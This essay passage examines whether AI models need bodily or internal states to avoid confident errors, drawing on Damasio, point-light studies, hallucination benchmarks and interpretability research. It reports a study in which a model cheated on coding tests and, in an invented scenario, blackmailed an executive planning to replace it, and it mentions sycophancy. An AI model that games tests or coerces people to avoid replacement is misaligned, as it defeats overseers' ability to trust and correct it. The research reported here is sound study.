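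*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects Damasio's hypothesis. In the review's description of his account, the brain first evaluates a reward or punishment, the body responds, and the brain then senses that response. If so, the body's reaction can't contain more information about a deck of cards than the brain already had, though it might make a warning harder to ignore.

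Even if Damasio is right, the outside check in this game is the money players win or lose. A somatic marker would carry the result of earlier checks into the next choice. That would be useful, and something similar could have helped Claudius, the AI shopkeeper that broke its promise about discount codes. But if somebody secretly swapped the decks, the same feeling would steer players away from the decks that were now good until they had lost enough money to change it.

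### What Damasio and his co-authors think AI lacks

In a paper on embodiment in AI, Kadambi, Damasio and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, which means sensing and acting in the world, from internal embodiment, which means continuously tracking one's own internal states. A robot arm has some external embodiment, but in their view current models have no internal embodiment.

They argue that signals from inside the body are a different kind of data from sights and sounds, because an organism has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits to stay alive. The brain therefore holds its expectations about these quantities very firmly, which makes K small in the formula for weighing evidence. A person whose temperature reaches 39°C in hot weather sweats until it falls, rather than coming to expect 39°C. Bodily signals are thus good for regulating a body but less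 promising for correcting beliefs, since the expectation stays fixed and the body changes to match it.

Marco Iacoboni, a co-author, says in UCLA Health's announcement that without internal costs a model has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports a more specific prediction, that an AI with a stronger sense of internal embodiment would delay answering or look for more information when it was unsure, instead of making its best guess as it does now.

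### Figures made of dots

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns point-light figures. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson described films of people moving in the dark with small lights on their joints. Viewers see only about a dozen dots, yet quickly recognise a person. When Kadambi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 a still picture of this kind, the model described the picture as a constellation. Some later Gemini models recognised a body, but failed when the researchers turned the picture 20 degrees.

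*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 228 clips of actions such as sweeping a floor or shaking hands. Models had to choose the right description from three. On the clips of one person, they scored about 34 to 41%, when guessing would give 33%. People scored 93%, but only two people took the test. The models received eight small, consecutive frames from the middle of each clip. At 30 frames a second, that covers about a quarter of a second, less than one walking step, so the low scores may be due as much to the short footage as to the models' lack of a body.

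Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* that more than 90% of 53 models could not draw even a basic human figure with dots. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) includes point-light figures in a test meant to distinguish people from AI agents.

Evolution and a lot of watching probably explain much of people's success with these displays, which UCLA Health attributes to a lifetime of bodily experience. Newborn babies already respond to the displays, as Kadambi's group mentions in both papers, and newly hatched chicks prefer them to randomly moving dots. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born without arms, or with very short ones, could generally recognise and predict arm movements as well as other people, even though they had never made the movements themselves.

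Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix many of these perceptual failures. If so, the failures are not good evidence that models fail because they lack a body. Even a model that still fails after more training might just be bad at processing motion. To isolate the effect of internal embodiment, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that one also had to monitor internal variables such as energy or confidence. They could then compare how often each copy made confident mistakes about history or medicine.

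One test that Kadambi and colleagues propose requires a model to keep a simulated energy level or temperature stable, even when this interferes with its task. Another checks whether the model helps a second agent in distress, and a third checks whether it can monitor itself. A model could do very well on the first test and still invent facts, because keeping an energy level or temperature stable doesn't require it to be right about anything else.

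### How often models guess

A better test of the prediction about guessing already exists. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which a model may decline to answer. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

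This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The company also reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. If two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right, the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers on the other 40, and the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24.

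A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The company therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. With its rate of 11%, that implies it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three, the lowest of which scored 46, so it got at most about 48% right. It may have declined some questions that it could have answered.

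None of these models has a body, so a body can't explain why one of them guesses about fifteen times as often as another. A low rate of guessing doesn't seem to require a body either. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate it reported was 17%, though the questions have changed since then, which makes that figure hard to compare with 4%.

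Nobody has tested a model with internal embodiment, so the figures can't show that it would be useless. They also cover only short factual questions and include no scores for people. Kadambi and colleagues could reply that a model with a rate of 4% must already have some of the internal monitoring they recommend. If so, a model can acquire that monitoring without simulated hunger or fatigue.

### Why training rewards a guess

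*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains guessing without mentioning bodies. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the problem starts when a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling rules from many examples, but one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

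A model could still learn to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Training models to do well on such tests is therefore likely to produce models that guess.

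Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set a penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% likely would gain half a point.

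Kalai and colleagues contrast models with people, who learn the value of admitting uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks". This resembles the case for embodiment, but their example of a hard knock is the embarrassment of inventing someone's birthday, which depends on other people finding out. They also point out that students bluff in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, which suggests that having a body isn't enough to prevent bluffing.

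Human ratings can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so models learn to sound confident. Yet *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of uncertainty, and that their confidence on multiple-choice questions matches their accuracy reasonably well. A model that guesses despite such a signal fails the last of the three conditions for a working corrective, because the signal doesn't change what the model does.

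### A state that makes a model cheat

Some internal signals change what a model does, and not always for the better. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed each story. To isolate a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the activity across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could then measure, strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model worked on something else.

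The patterns respond to what a situation means. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, the pattern for fear grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

In one experiment, the model had to write programs that could pass their tests only by cheating. One program had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as attempts failed, stayed strong while the model considered cheating, and weakened when the cheat passed. To test whether the pattern contributed to the cheating, the researchers changed its strength across seven such tasks. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they weakened the pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. Cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as they strengthened the pattern for calm.

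The failed tests were outside checks, and they correctly showed that the program was too slow. But they coincided with an internal state, desperation, that made the model more likely to get around the tests than to accept the result. When the researchers strengthened this state, the model's written reasoning could still look calm, so a reader might not have noticed anything wrong.

Other patterns acted more like a brake. In an invented scenario, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant and discovered that a company executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and fell to zero when they strengthened the one for calm. Weakening the pattern for nervousness increased blackmail. But strengthening calm made the model more likely to give in to users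 who were wrong, so a pattern that prevents one kind of error can encourage another.

These results weaken Iacoboni's claim that AI has nothing comparable to the internal states that regulate people, though he may be right that such states don't persist. The patterns mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model seemed to recompute them from the text as it went. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

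### Having something at stake

Some critics think the main problem with AI is that it lacks feelings. In *Why Embodied Knowledge Matters and Why AI Doesn't Understand*, published in KMWorld, the writer David Weinberger argues that machine learning systems "have nothing at stake". A model follows its rules without caring about them, as a knife doesn't care whether anyone sharpens it. He thinks caring involves the whole body and mind, so a system without a body can't care whether it is right.

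Functionalists hold that what matters about a mental state is what it does, so they would reply that any signal with the same effects would serve as well. A smoke alarm, for example, wakes the household even though it has nothing at stake in a fire. Kadambi's group largely accepts this for AI. UCLA Health reports that the internal states the group proposes need not copy human biology and could be persistent signals for states such as uncertainty and confidence. Damasio's as-if loop also supports the functionalist reply, since it allows the brain to do without the bodily reaction.

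Weinberger may still be right about caring, but correcting errors depends on the effects. The best argument for having something at stake is that it covers mistakes nobody thought to test for. For example, a carpenter who sleeps under his own shelf has a reason to worry about anything that could bring it down.

A person can have a great deal at stake without becoming more accurate. Charles Laughead lost his college job over the flood prophecy, which gave him a strong reason to hope it was true. When the flood did not arrive, he went on believing in messages from space. Many mistakes also have no consequences for the person who makes them.

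Iacoboni suggests that AI may need "vulnerabilities" as well as internal checks. The blackmail experiment is a reason for caution about adding them. The threat of replacement gave the model something to lose, at least within the story, and the versions of the scenario that produced the most blackmail also produced more desperation. A penalty like the one Kalai and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, because it depends on whether an answer is wrong, not on what happens to the model.
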